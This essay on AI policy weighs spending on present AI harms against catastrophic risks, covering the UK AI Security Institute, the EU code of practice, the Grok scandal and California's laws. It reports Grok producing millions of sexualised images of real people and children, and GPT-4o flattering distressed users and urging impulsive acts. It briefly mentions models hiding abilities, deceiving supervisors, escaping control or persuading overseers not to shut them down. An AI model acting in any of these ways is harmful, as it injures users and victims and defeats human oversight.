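On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the organisation the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study serious risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, partly on ways to stop abusers from making sexual images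 of children with AI.

Kyle added that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. That is true of most of its work, but not of the partial focus on bias, which the government had just removed.

Kyle (2025) gave his reasons ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months, and that policymakers needed scientific evidence about the most serious risks. He also thought the new remit matched what the public expected of such a body, though he cited no survey. He left bias to his department's other programmes, naming its work on AI assurance, which aims to ensure that the economy adopts AI safely, and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports projects against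 discrimination by AI. When the government launched the challenge in October 2023, it offered up to £400,000, about 0.6% of the £66 million the institute now receives each year. The gap is very large, even though a grant scheme costs less to run than a testing laboratory.

Several research groups objected. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute, an American group critical of the technology industry, saw the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a move towards military uses of AI. It warned that attackers could exploit weaknesses in these models, so relying on them could itself endanger national security.

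In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), the Center for AI Policy feared that the shift from "safety" to "security" would dangerously narrow the focus. "Safety" covers harm of any kind, including harm from faulty machines, while "security" usually implies an attacker. A recruitment program that rejects qualified applicants because of their ethnicity does harm without any attacker, and an organisation that thinks only about attackers might never test it.

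But an AI system that slips out of human control doesn't need an attacker either, and Kyle kept that risk in the remit. His letter cited the first *International AI Safety Report* when it raised the possibility that danger could come from the models themselves. The government kept the risks that it regarded as crimes or as dangers to the whole country, and sent discrimination elsewhere. It therefore did not choose security over safety in the Center's sense, or future harms over present ones, since fraud and child sexual abuse images are present harms and gained a team of their own.

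### What the institute does with its budget

The AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. It tests leading models before and after release, under agreements with the companies. Much of its research concerns severe risks. Its staff measure how much models can help with cyberattacks and how well safeguards prevent misuse. They study *alignment* (whether a system reliably behaves as its developers intended) and *control* (how people can supervise a system that does not). They also test *autonomy*, for example whether a model could copy itself or carry out AI research alone.

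Two other research areas are closer to daily life. "Human influence" covers the use of AI to change people's views and reduce their independence, and "societal resilience" covers how society can cope as important sectors adopt AI. The institute's website does not break down the £66 million by subject, so it is unclear how much these two areas receive.

The institute's work on influence includes *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues from the institute and several universities had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. The same techniques also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. These findings are useful to people worried about upcoming elections and to people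 worried that a future system could persuade its supervisors not to switch it off.

The institute has also looked at emotional reliance on chatbots. Milmo (2025) reported in The Guardian that a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support. The figure doesn't measure harm, and many of those people may have benefited. With use this common, a test of how a chatbot treats a distressed user would be relevant to millions of people, even though the word "security" in the institute's name hardly suggests such a test.

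The institute is large for a public body of its kind. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the American equivalent at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million. Spending it all in one year would nearly triple the institute's budget, to £186 million, while spreading it over four years would raise the annual budget by about 45%, to £96 million.

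The rest of the package shows similar priorities. techUK's *Budget Bytes*, a summary by the technology industry's trade association, puts the total at more than £700 million, of which more than £415 million is for AI security. Besides the institute's share, the security money includes £165 million for defences against biological threats, £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" and £70 million for a centre that will search for weaknesses in computer systems. An institute that studies AI's economic effects gets another £23 million. techUK's list of highlights includes no programme against discrimination or for privacy.

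On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the institute believed, but was not certain, that AI capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records that he had asked the institute to publish a letter about the growing risks, and that he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He also disclosed that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, which had to take some services offline. Better cyber defences would help with that present harm and with some of the future risks in the institute's letter, so spending on them does not have to favour one over the other.

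### Discrimination, privacy and the bills in Parliament

Several regulators handle the subjects the institute gave up. Computer Weekly reports that at least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI and that none deals only with AI. The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces discrimination law, the Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law, and Ofcom regulates online services. Officials from these three gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the equality commission, told the committee that resources were the greatest hurdle.

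The Information Commissioner's Office was more confident about its legal powers, calling the challenges to privacy complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. Both regulators may be right, since a law can be good even if regulators don't have time to enforce it. In a UK Parliament transcript, another witness said that regulators were neither well resourced nor empowered to deal with AI, and that the remit of education regulators did not expressly cover technology in schools.

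The same witness said that officials had described the government's planned AI bill as dealing with "tomorrow's models, not today's", and expected it to do little about systems such as ChatGPT. Such a bill would be close to the future-only legislation that Swoboda and colleagues conceded could distract from present harms.

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a much broader law in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which drew on more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings. Its examples include sexual deepfakes of women and girls, software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, programs that flag workers for discipline without good reason, and facial recognition in public places. The committee wants a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator, and a ban on the most dangerous uses. According to Mondaq, the ban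 would cover subliminal techniques, the inappropriate use of biometric data, and the development of very powerful systems such as superintelligence, with the details to follow a public consultation. The committee therefore wants the law to address both present harms and future risks.

The committee also saw a problem with how Kyle divided the work. According to its notice, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to stop dangerous ones. The institute tests models before release, but only with the developers' agreement, and it no longer focuses on bias. The equality commission may therefore learn about a biased model only after people have lost jobs or benefits because of it.

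The government had two months to reply. Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026) still described the reply as expected in *AI & Human Rights*, dated 17 November, three days after the deadline. Ministers had spoken about legislation in general terms. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* on 8 October that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Four days later the AI minister, Narayan (2026), promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary". He began with social harms, mentioning the ban on using AI to make intimate images without consent, then turned to the institute and increasingly powerful systems. He did not say which would come first in a bill.

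On 18 November a second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked for a different bill. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, starting with the lack of a definition of unacceptable harm. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the MPs want a law in the next parliamentary session and a regulator, separate from the institute, that could pause risky training or forbid a release. They believe elected ministers should decide which risks are acceptable, using technical evidence from the institute. At present companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them.

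### Private money

Foundations also divide money between these subjects. In October 2025 ten American foundations, led by the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network, announced a coalition called Humanity AI and pledged about $500 million over five years. Its priorities are democracy, education, the humanities and culture, work, and security. In November 2023 foundations had pledged more than $200 million for efforts against current harms, without a timetable. The Ford Foundation and MacArthur took part in both pledges, so adding the two figures may count some grants twice. Individual grants in this field are often modest. In August 2023, for instance, Ford gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI.

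The best-known private funder of research on catastrophic risks is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In February 2025 it invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, supports similar work through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Some projects combine public and private money, such as the Alignment Project, which the UK government set up under the institute's leadership. It offers researchers grants of up to £1 million and up to £5 million in computing credits from Amazon's cloud company.

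| Money | Amount | Period | What the total counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £66 million | One year | The budget of a body that tests models and does research |
| Humanity AI | About $500 million | Five years | Pledges for work on AI in democracy, education, culture, employment and security |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | About $40 million | Five months | Planned grants for technical safety research |
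| UK Research and Innovation | £1.6 billion | Four years | Public funding for AI research and development of many kinds |

The last row, from the UK government, is there for scale. Most of that money is not for preventing harm at all.

Spread over five years, Humanity AI's pledge comes to $100 million a year, somewhat more than the institute's budget of roughly $80 million. This doesn't show that present harms get more money than future risks, because the coalition's total also covers schools and the arts, and the institute's also covers work against child abuse images. A pledge also differs from money already spent. Computing credits are even harder to value. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million of them to Britain's new biosecurity laboratory, but providing them may cost the companies much less than the price they charge customers. None of these totals includes the salaries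 of safety staff inside AI companies.

A fair comparison would count money spent in the same year and sort each grant by the harm it addresses. Some grants would still fit in both categories, as the persuasion experiment does. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call for closer integration between researchers who study social harms and those who study catastrophic ones. If funders followed that advice, the two totals would be even harder to separate.

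### Comparing certain lives with a small chance of disaster

Suppose that a funder can afford only one of two programmes, which cost the same. The numbers here are invented. Programme A will certainly save 100 lives, perhaps by correcting a medical chatbot that gives dangerous advice. Programme B works against an event that would kill 100 million people. If Δ is again the reduction in the chance of the disaster, B saves Δ × 100,000,000 lives in expectation. The two programmes tie when this equals 100:

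Δ = 100 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.000001

So B is as good as A if it lowers the chance of disaster by one in a million.

Nobody can measure such a small change. If the chance of the event is 1% without B and 0.9999% with it, the usual formula for comparing two proportions shows that an experiment would need about 155 billion worlds with B and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The funder has to estimate Δ from indirect evidence, such as how many more attacks a new safeguard blocks, and from arguments about how much that matters. If the estimate is one in 100,000, B saves 1,000 lives in expectation, ten times as many as A, but if it is one in ten million, B saves 10, a tenth as many as A. Two well-informed people could hold these different estimates, and neither could prove the other wrong.

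B could also increase the danger. Research that makes a model easier to control may also make it more profitable, and so speed up the development of riskier models. If there is a 60% chance that B lowers the risk by two in a million and a 40% chance that it raises it by the same amount, the expected reduction is 0.4 in a million. B then saves only 40 lives in expectation, and A is the better choice.

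A greater disaster makes the evidence problem worse, because B can win the comparison with a smaller effect, and a smaller effect is harder to detect. For an event that would kill all eight billion people alive, the two programmes tie when Δ is one in 80 million. If future generations also count, the reduction needed is even smaller.

The value of more work on a problem depends partly on how much others already do. The first good test for whether a model helps with biological weapons may be worth far more than the fiftieth. Effective altruists, who try to find where money does the most good, call a problem *neglected* if it receives few resources for its size. Neglect was a reasonable argument for Kyle's decision, because Britain already had discrimination law and regulators to enforce it. The argument is weaker if those regulators lack staff and cannot examine models before release, as the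 human rights committee heard.

A problem also has to be *tractable*, meaning that extra effort can reduce it. An employer can compare how a recruitment program rates identical applications under different names, then change the program and repeat the comparison. There is no equally direct test of whether a future superintelligent system will obey people. But present harms are not always easier to measure. Testers can measure quite well how much a model helps with a known cyberattack, while nobody has an agreed way to measure how years of conversation with chatbots affect a teenager.

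AI harms differ in how easily people can undo them. An agency can repay a benefit that a faulty program wrongly refused, although the months of poverty are harder to put right. Extinction is permanent, which is a reason to act before the evidence is complete. The same reason applies to some present decisions, such as releasing a model that anyone can download, and the business committee wants stronger safeguards for those releases.

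The funder might also pay for a study before deciding. Suppose that Δ is equally likely to be three in a million or zero. B then saves 150 lives in expectation, which beats A's 100. If a study could reveal the true value of Δ, then half the time the funder would learn that B works, choose it and save 300 lives in expectation. The other half of the time, the funder would choose A and save 100. The average is 200 rather than 150, so the study is worth 50 lives before its cost. A study that didn't change anyone's estimate would add nothing to the decision. Work on present harms can also produce knowledge that informs such choices, since a method for explaining why a chatbot flatters its users might later help to detect a model that deceives its supervisors.

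The calculation gives every life the same weight, regardless of who loses it or why. The human rights committee found the risks particularly acute for groups that already face disadvantage. A prisoner whom a program has wrongly profiled has a claim to fair treatment now, and it seems wrong to answer that the money reduces a risk to strangers by one in a million. But a catastrophe would kill members of disadvantaged groups along with everyone else, and people not yet born cannot put their case to a committee. Arithmetic cannot settle how much weight each of these claims deserves.

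Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) illustrates a final, general reason to distrust very small probabilities. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for an enormous reward the next day. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but the mugger can keep raising the reward until it exceeds the value of the wallet even when multiplied by the tiny chance that he is honest. A funder who follows expected value without limit can be tricked in the same way by anyone who describes a large enough disaster.

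One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but a funder who applied this rule to each project separately could reject a thousand projects that each lower the chance of the disaster by one in a million. Together, those projects would lower it by about one in a thousand, saving 100,000 lives in expectation. Unlike the reward in the mugger's story, the danger itself may not be remote. Someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate can regard extinction as a serious possibility and still expect any one programme to achieve little.

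### Which resources compete

The distraction argument is strongest where a resource is limited and nobody can quickly supply more.

Work on present harms and work on future risks compete most clearly for expert staff. The business committee found that the institute depends on its ability to attract talent. An engineer who can test whether a model hides its abilities could probably also test whether it treats people with different names unequally, but she cannot do both in the same week. There is little competition for other specialists, since a virologist would be of little use on a discrimination case. Universities can train more engineers over ten years, so the shortage affects this year's budget more than long-term plans.

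Testing time before a release is even harder to expand. If a company gives the institute ten working days with a new model and ten people are qualified to test it, the institute has 100 person-days. If tests for cyberattacks take 60 and tests for biological weapons take 30, only ten are left for persuasion, emotional reliance and everything else. Extra money would not help much once testing begins, because the institute could not hire and train new testers in time. Automated tests can make better use of the period, and the institute publishes much of its testing software, including a tool called Inspect, so that others can build on it. A regulator with the power to delay a release, as the business committee proposes, could lengthen the testing period.

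Parliament's time is also limited. The human rights committee wants a broad AI bill, the business committee wants one on safety and security, and Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* mentions an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, the latest of several proposals from individual members. Ministers could save debating time by combining much of this in a single law, but a dispute over superintelligence could then delay the rules on facial recognition, which do not depend on it. Separate bills would avoid that problem, but the government would have to decide which went first.

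Funding can grow more easily than the supply of qualified staff. The £120 million for the institute did not have to come from the equality commission, and a foundation can attract new donors by taking up a new cause. Within a fixed departmental budget, however, money spent on one purpose can't be spent on another. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that public concern is the least limited of all. But if more concern only leads to more money, it won't quickly increase the number of qualified testers.

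## Europe's code of practice and the Grok image scandal

While British ministers set their institute's priorities by changing its remit, the European Union set priorities for companies through a code of practice published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four kinds of severe risk, but they have more say over whether to assess discrimination, threats to privacy or sexual images of real people. xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, said it would sign that chapter. Less than six months after the code was published, Grok users made sexualised images of real people in enormous numbers.

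### What the law and the code require

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Article 55 requires them to test these models, including by deliberately attacking them, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the models from intruders. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

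Article 3 defines a *systemic risk* by three conditions. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale from the model's developer to the businesses that build products on the model and to their customers.

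A company could interpret that definition in many ways, so 13 independent experts wrote a code explaining what compliance involves. Signing is voluntary, but companies that decline do not get the legal certainty that signatories do. Two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, applies only to the few with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission.

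In the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), Samwald, Bengio and colleagues specify four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** a model helps people to cause attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier for beginners to obtain.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
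- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model helps someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

For each of these, the company writes scenarios of how the harm might come about, gathers outside information, tests the model and estimates the risk. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote itself. If the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the steps. It must complete the process before it puts the model on the market, and report to the Commission's AI Office.

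Few people are qualified to run the tests. Samwald and colleagues suggest that testers should have a relevant doctorate or equivalent research record, experience of designing a recognised test, or three years' work in the field. A company therefore needs such people to test subjects on the compulsory list before every major release, while their work on other subjects depends on the company first deciding that those subjects matter enough.

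### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields' guide *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks, and the second would still have required companies to assess it. Discrimination might count as a systemic risk because, if a popular model rates job applicants from some ethnic groups lower, every recruitment product built on that model may repeat the fault.

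In the third draft, the experts moved discrimination to an appendix of optional risks for "potential consideration", which also covered other threats to fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* notes that the only risks still compulsory were the four that appear in the final text.

5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter from a children's rights charity and other groups, asked the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, to reverse the change. The signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 and the AI governance think tank The Future Society. They objected that companies would no longer have to look for such risks and could choose which ones to examine. Independent assessors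 would then see only the risks the company had chosen, and businesses building on the model might never learn about the others.

In the letter, the signatories also reply to each of the drafters' reasons, as they understood them. One reason was that the drafters wanted to make compliance as easy as possible by following safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories replied that only one of the frameworks the drafters cited meaningfully addressed human rights and child sexual abuse content, and that Google's and Meta's left out bias and discrimination altogether.

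Their reply shows that the process was circular, because the drafters modelled companies' obligations on frameworks that companies had already written, mainly about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. This is better evidence for part of the distraction argument than most of what Swoboda and colleagues considered, because the companies' own choice of risks seems to have influenced an official list. It does not show that talk of extinction caused the change. Bengio, who had signed the 2023 extinction statement, co-chaired the chapter, but the letter's signatories thought the chairs were under "huge pressure" to shorten the code so that more companies would sign.

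The drafters also reasoned that risks to fundamental rights arise more clearly in finished products, so the businesses that make those products are better placed to deal with them. This is partly right, because a recruitment company knows which jobs it is filling and can compare how its product treats different applicants. But it usually cannot change the data used to train the underlying model. If a hundred companies build on the same biased model, each may have to find and work around the problem separately. The signatories pointed out that the Act makes model developers responsible for systemic risks even when other businesses have duties of their own.

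The drafters' last reason was legal. They interpreted the Act to mean that a systemic risk must result from high-impact capabilities, and much weaker models can discriminate too. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) called this interpretation too narrow. It cited Recital 110, an explanatory passage in the Act that gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act also complained to Virkkunen in March 2025.

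The drafters relied on the definition's condition that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, and the critics relied on its words about fundamental rights and reach. A strict reading of "specific" would also count against risks on the compulsory list, because people can run propaganda campaigns or cyberattacks with weaker models too. The list makes more sense if a risk qualifies when greater capabilities make it substantially worse. On that reading, discrimination might also qualify, since employers are more likely to hand decisions to a model that performs well at other tasks. The drafters had a reasonable legal argument for leaving discrimination out, but the definition did not require them to.

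### What the final text says on fundamental rights

The final code is stronger on this point than the third draft. It lists risks to fundamental rights as one of five general types, alongside risks to public health, safety, public security and society as a whole. A company listing possible systemic risks must draw on examples that include risks to non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, public mental health and democratic processes. Samwald and colleagues also name child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

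The chapter also mentions fundamental rights elsewhere. Companies must always assess the risk of harmful manipulation, which can undermine those rights and exploit people based on protected characteristics such as ethnicity. They must also consider tendencies such as "discriminatory bias" and disregard for fundamental rights as possible sources of systemic risk.

So a signatory has to consider discrimination, but it does not always have to carry out the full assessment. Suppose a company notes that its model might treat job applicants unequally. It then considers whether this risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, could significantly affect the EU market and could spread at scale. If it concludes that the risk is not specific to those capabilities because older models had the same fault, it can stop there. For biological weapons, it must continue with scenarios and tests even if it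 thinks the danger is small.

The experts included rules for doubtful cases. Companies should interpret the appendix in good faith, considering how likely and how severe a harm is, and apply the precautionary principle when the science is incomplete, which is one response to the evidence dilemma. These rules make it harder to dismiss a serious risk on a technicality, but the company that wants to sell the model still makes the initial judgement.

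### What Grok's users made

In late December 2025, users of the social network X, which Elon Musk owns, began asking the chatbot Grok to alter photographs of real people. Grok has an account on X, so a user could reply to somebody's photograph with a short request and Grok would post the result publicly. Users had it undress women and children or put them in bikinis and sexual poses. One victim was Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister.

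The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, each estimated how many sexualised images Grok posted. The Times article *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days* describes both methods. The Times journalists used one AI model to find images that contained women and another to judge whether those images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center classified a random sample of Grok's images with the help of AI and applied the result to the estimated total of 4.6 million. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the Center's figures.

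| | The New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 from 1–7 January | 20,000 from 29 December–8 January |
| What it counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women and children |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% (12,995 of 20,000) |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million in nine days | 3.0 million in 11 days |

The sample included 101 sexualised images of children. If 101 in 20,000 is typical, the total is

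101 ÷ 20,000 × 4,620,000 ≈ 23,300

This figure is less precise than the overall one because it is based on so few images. Sampling error gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, even if the centre classified every image correctly.

The total of three million depends more on how each group defined a sexualised image. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the centre included people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. A realistic swimsuit picture would therefore count even if it showed an invented adult or a user who had asked for a picture of herself. This means the total doesn't measure how many people were victims, nor does the figure of 23,000 measure how many images a court would find illegal. But the lower estimate for women alone is still 1.8 million, and The New York Times reported that the number of images generated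 in a few days exceeded the collections on other websites for sexual deepfakes.

Grok was not the only source of sexualized images. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh reports for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch that other posts on the network advertised ways to see a neighbour or acquaintance without clothes. X blocked the group's research into the problem.

### How xAI and the regulators responded

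On 9 January X limited Grok's image requests on the network to paying subscribers, who could still make such pictures. On 14 January the company announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Reuters journalists later found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when the journalists told it that those people had not consented.

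Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and authorities in several other countries began investigations. In Britain, Ofcom investigated whether X had broken the Online Safety Act, which requires online services to protect people from illegal content. In an October update, Ofcom reported that it had examined how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it and how X decided what to remove, but had not yet decided whether X had complied. Before ruling against X, Ofcom would have to publish provisional findings and let the company respond.

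The investigation led to changes before Ofcom reached a verdict. Ofcom found that accounts without age checks could sometimes open pornography on X, and X changed its service. *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, had also stopped British users from making or sharing pornographic content with the separate Grok app.

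The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large online platforms to identify and reduce the risks from their services. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, still treated the investigation as open in December. She fears that if the Commission cannot enforce the law in a case involving child abuse images, it will struggle with harms such as disinformation, where people often disagree about what is illegal. She also describes intense pressure from the American government to enforce the law less strictly.

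### Whether anyone had foreseen the harm

A new and powerful model can surprise its developers, but people had warned about this kind of failure for months. In spring 2025, the 5Rights letter asked for compulsory assessment of intimate images and child abuse material. It quoted the first international safety report, which already described both as well-established harms. The final code mentioned both harms by name.

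xAI must have known about the code, because it had decided which part to accept. The Standard's *Musks xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* reports that the company said it would sign that chapter because it "supports AI safety". It rejected the rest, calling the copyright provisions an over-reach and some other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation". The chapter it chose was the one that mentions non-consensual intimate images.

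That did not oblige xAI to assess them fully. It could have argued that "nudify" programs had existed for years, so the danger was not specific to the most advanced models. It could also have argued that the chapter covers models, whereas the harm came from connecting one to a social network. The second argument would have been weaker, since signatories are supposed to consider other software they might foreseeably build a model into. In any case, the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act until August 2026.

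Europe had left much of this problem to other laws. Criminal law covers people who make or share sexual images of children, and the Digital Services Act covers what platforms do about such material. Relying on existing law means a company doesn't have to assess the same risk twice, and Kyle left discrimination to other British bodies for similar reasons. This approach works only if those responsible under the other laws carry out their duties.

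Vergnolle examined three of X's annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act. None of them mentioned Grok as a possible risk, though users could use it within the network. Based on the legal and technical links between the two, Vergnolle concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. In one report, X described child abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a "low risk item". Its assessment of risks to minors dealt mostly with checking users' ages, which does not protect a child whose photograph an adult has uploaded.

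Criminal law can punish users, but usually only after they have made the image, and it is slow when thousands of users are involved. The developer can refuse the request before the image is made.

The available evidence therefore suggests that people had foreseen the harm and the companies did too little to prevent it. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, while an outside estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of the year. With so few staff, compulsory work on four severe risks could easily leave no time for anything else, but nobody has shown that this happened at xAI. Vergnolle thinks the company removed safeguards, or never built them, because it put speed, edginess and market value first. Lawsuits also allege that xAI trained Grok on child abuse images and left out standard safeguards.

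Putting this harm on the compulsory list might still have helped, because someone at xAI would have had to write a scenario and test it. The test would have been simple, since users needed only a photograph and a few words. But xAI would also have decided for itself whether the result was acceptable. X had considered the risk of child abuse material on its network and called it low, so requiring an assessment does not guarantee that it will be honest or competent.

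### The ban on "nudification" systems

European lawmakers responded by adding a ban to the AI Act in 2026, and the ban took effect on 2 December. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped design it, thought the Commission had lacked the tools and perhaps the determination to deal with the problem. He told Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that he had therefore decided to target the technology instead of reprimanding platforms.

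Companies may no longer sell or operate AI systems in the EU that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers general-purpose services that lack sufficient protection against generating such material, and people who deliberately use AI to make it. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. Victims can complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

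A general-purpose image service can stay on the market even if its safeguards are imperfect. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) describes the requirement as "adequate technical safeguards", such as safe prompt design or the detection of abuse. What counts as adequate will matter a great deal for large services, because a filter that blocked 99.9% of three million forbidden requests would still let 3,000 images through. Grok's failure in January was different, because a service with a working filter would not have posted millions of sexualised images. The Commission has published draft guidelines on applying the ban, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

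On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of nudification apps. It made these requests under the Digital Services Act, an older law it is using to help enforce the ban. Yet the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites in the EU were still accessible that day, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, a summary of a Politico report. One day is too short to judge a ban, particularly when some operators may be outside the EU.

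The shortage of enforcers is a more lasting problem. More than a year after the deadline, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed the national authorities that the AI Act requires, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule when it had not vigorously enforced the ones it had. She has a strong case for Grok on X. The ban does more about small nudification websites, which do not have to produce the risk reports required of very large platforms such as X, but somebody still has to find their operators and take action against them.

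### California's two laws

In the same session, California's legislature passed SB 53, on catastrophic AI risks, and SB 243, on everyday chatbot use, without having to delay either bill for the other. State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. State senator Steve Padilla wrote SB 243, which Newsom signed on 13 October.

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical,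 biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 243 covers *companion chatbots*, which simulate a continuing social relationship with the user. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, its operator must disclose that it is AI. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. Even one person injured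 by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The two laws show that a legislature can deal with catastrophic risks without neglecting harm to individual users. They are weaker evidence that regulators can do both, because California left most of the work to the companies. A state that tested every model itself would have to divide its staff much as Britain's institute does.

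A state can also pass both kinds of law and still leave some harms uncovered. The Grok images would probably not meet SB 53's definition, because no single incident killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or destroyed $1 billion of property. SB 243's rule on explicit images protects children who talk to a companion chatbot, but not a woman or child whose photograph someone else gives to one. Victims in California would have to rely on the state's separate laws on sexual deepfakes, some of which Newsom signed in 2024.

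## ChatGPT's flattering update and users in distress

Grok's users asked for the harmful images, but a chatbot can also do harm when nobody asks for anything forbidden. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far more than the company had intended. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

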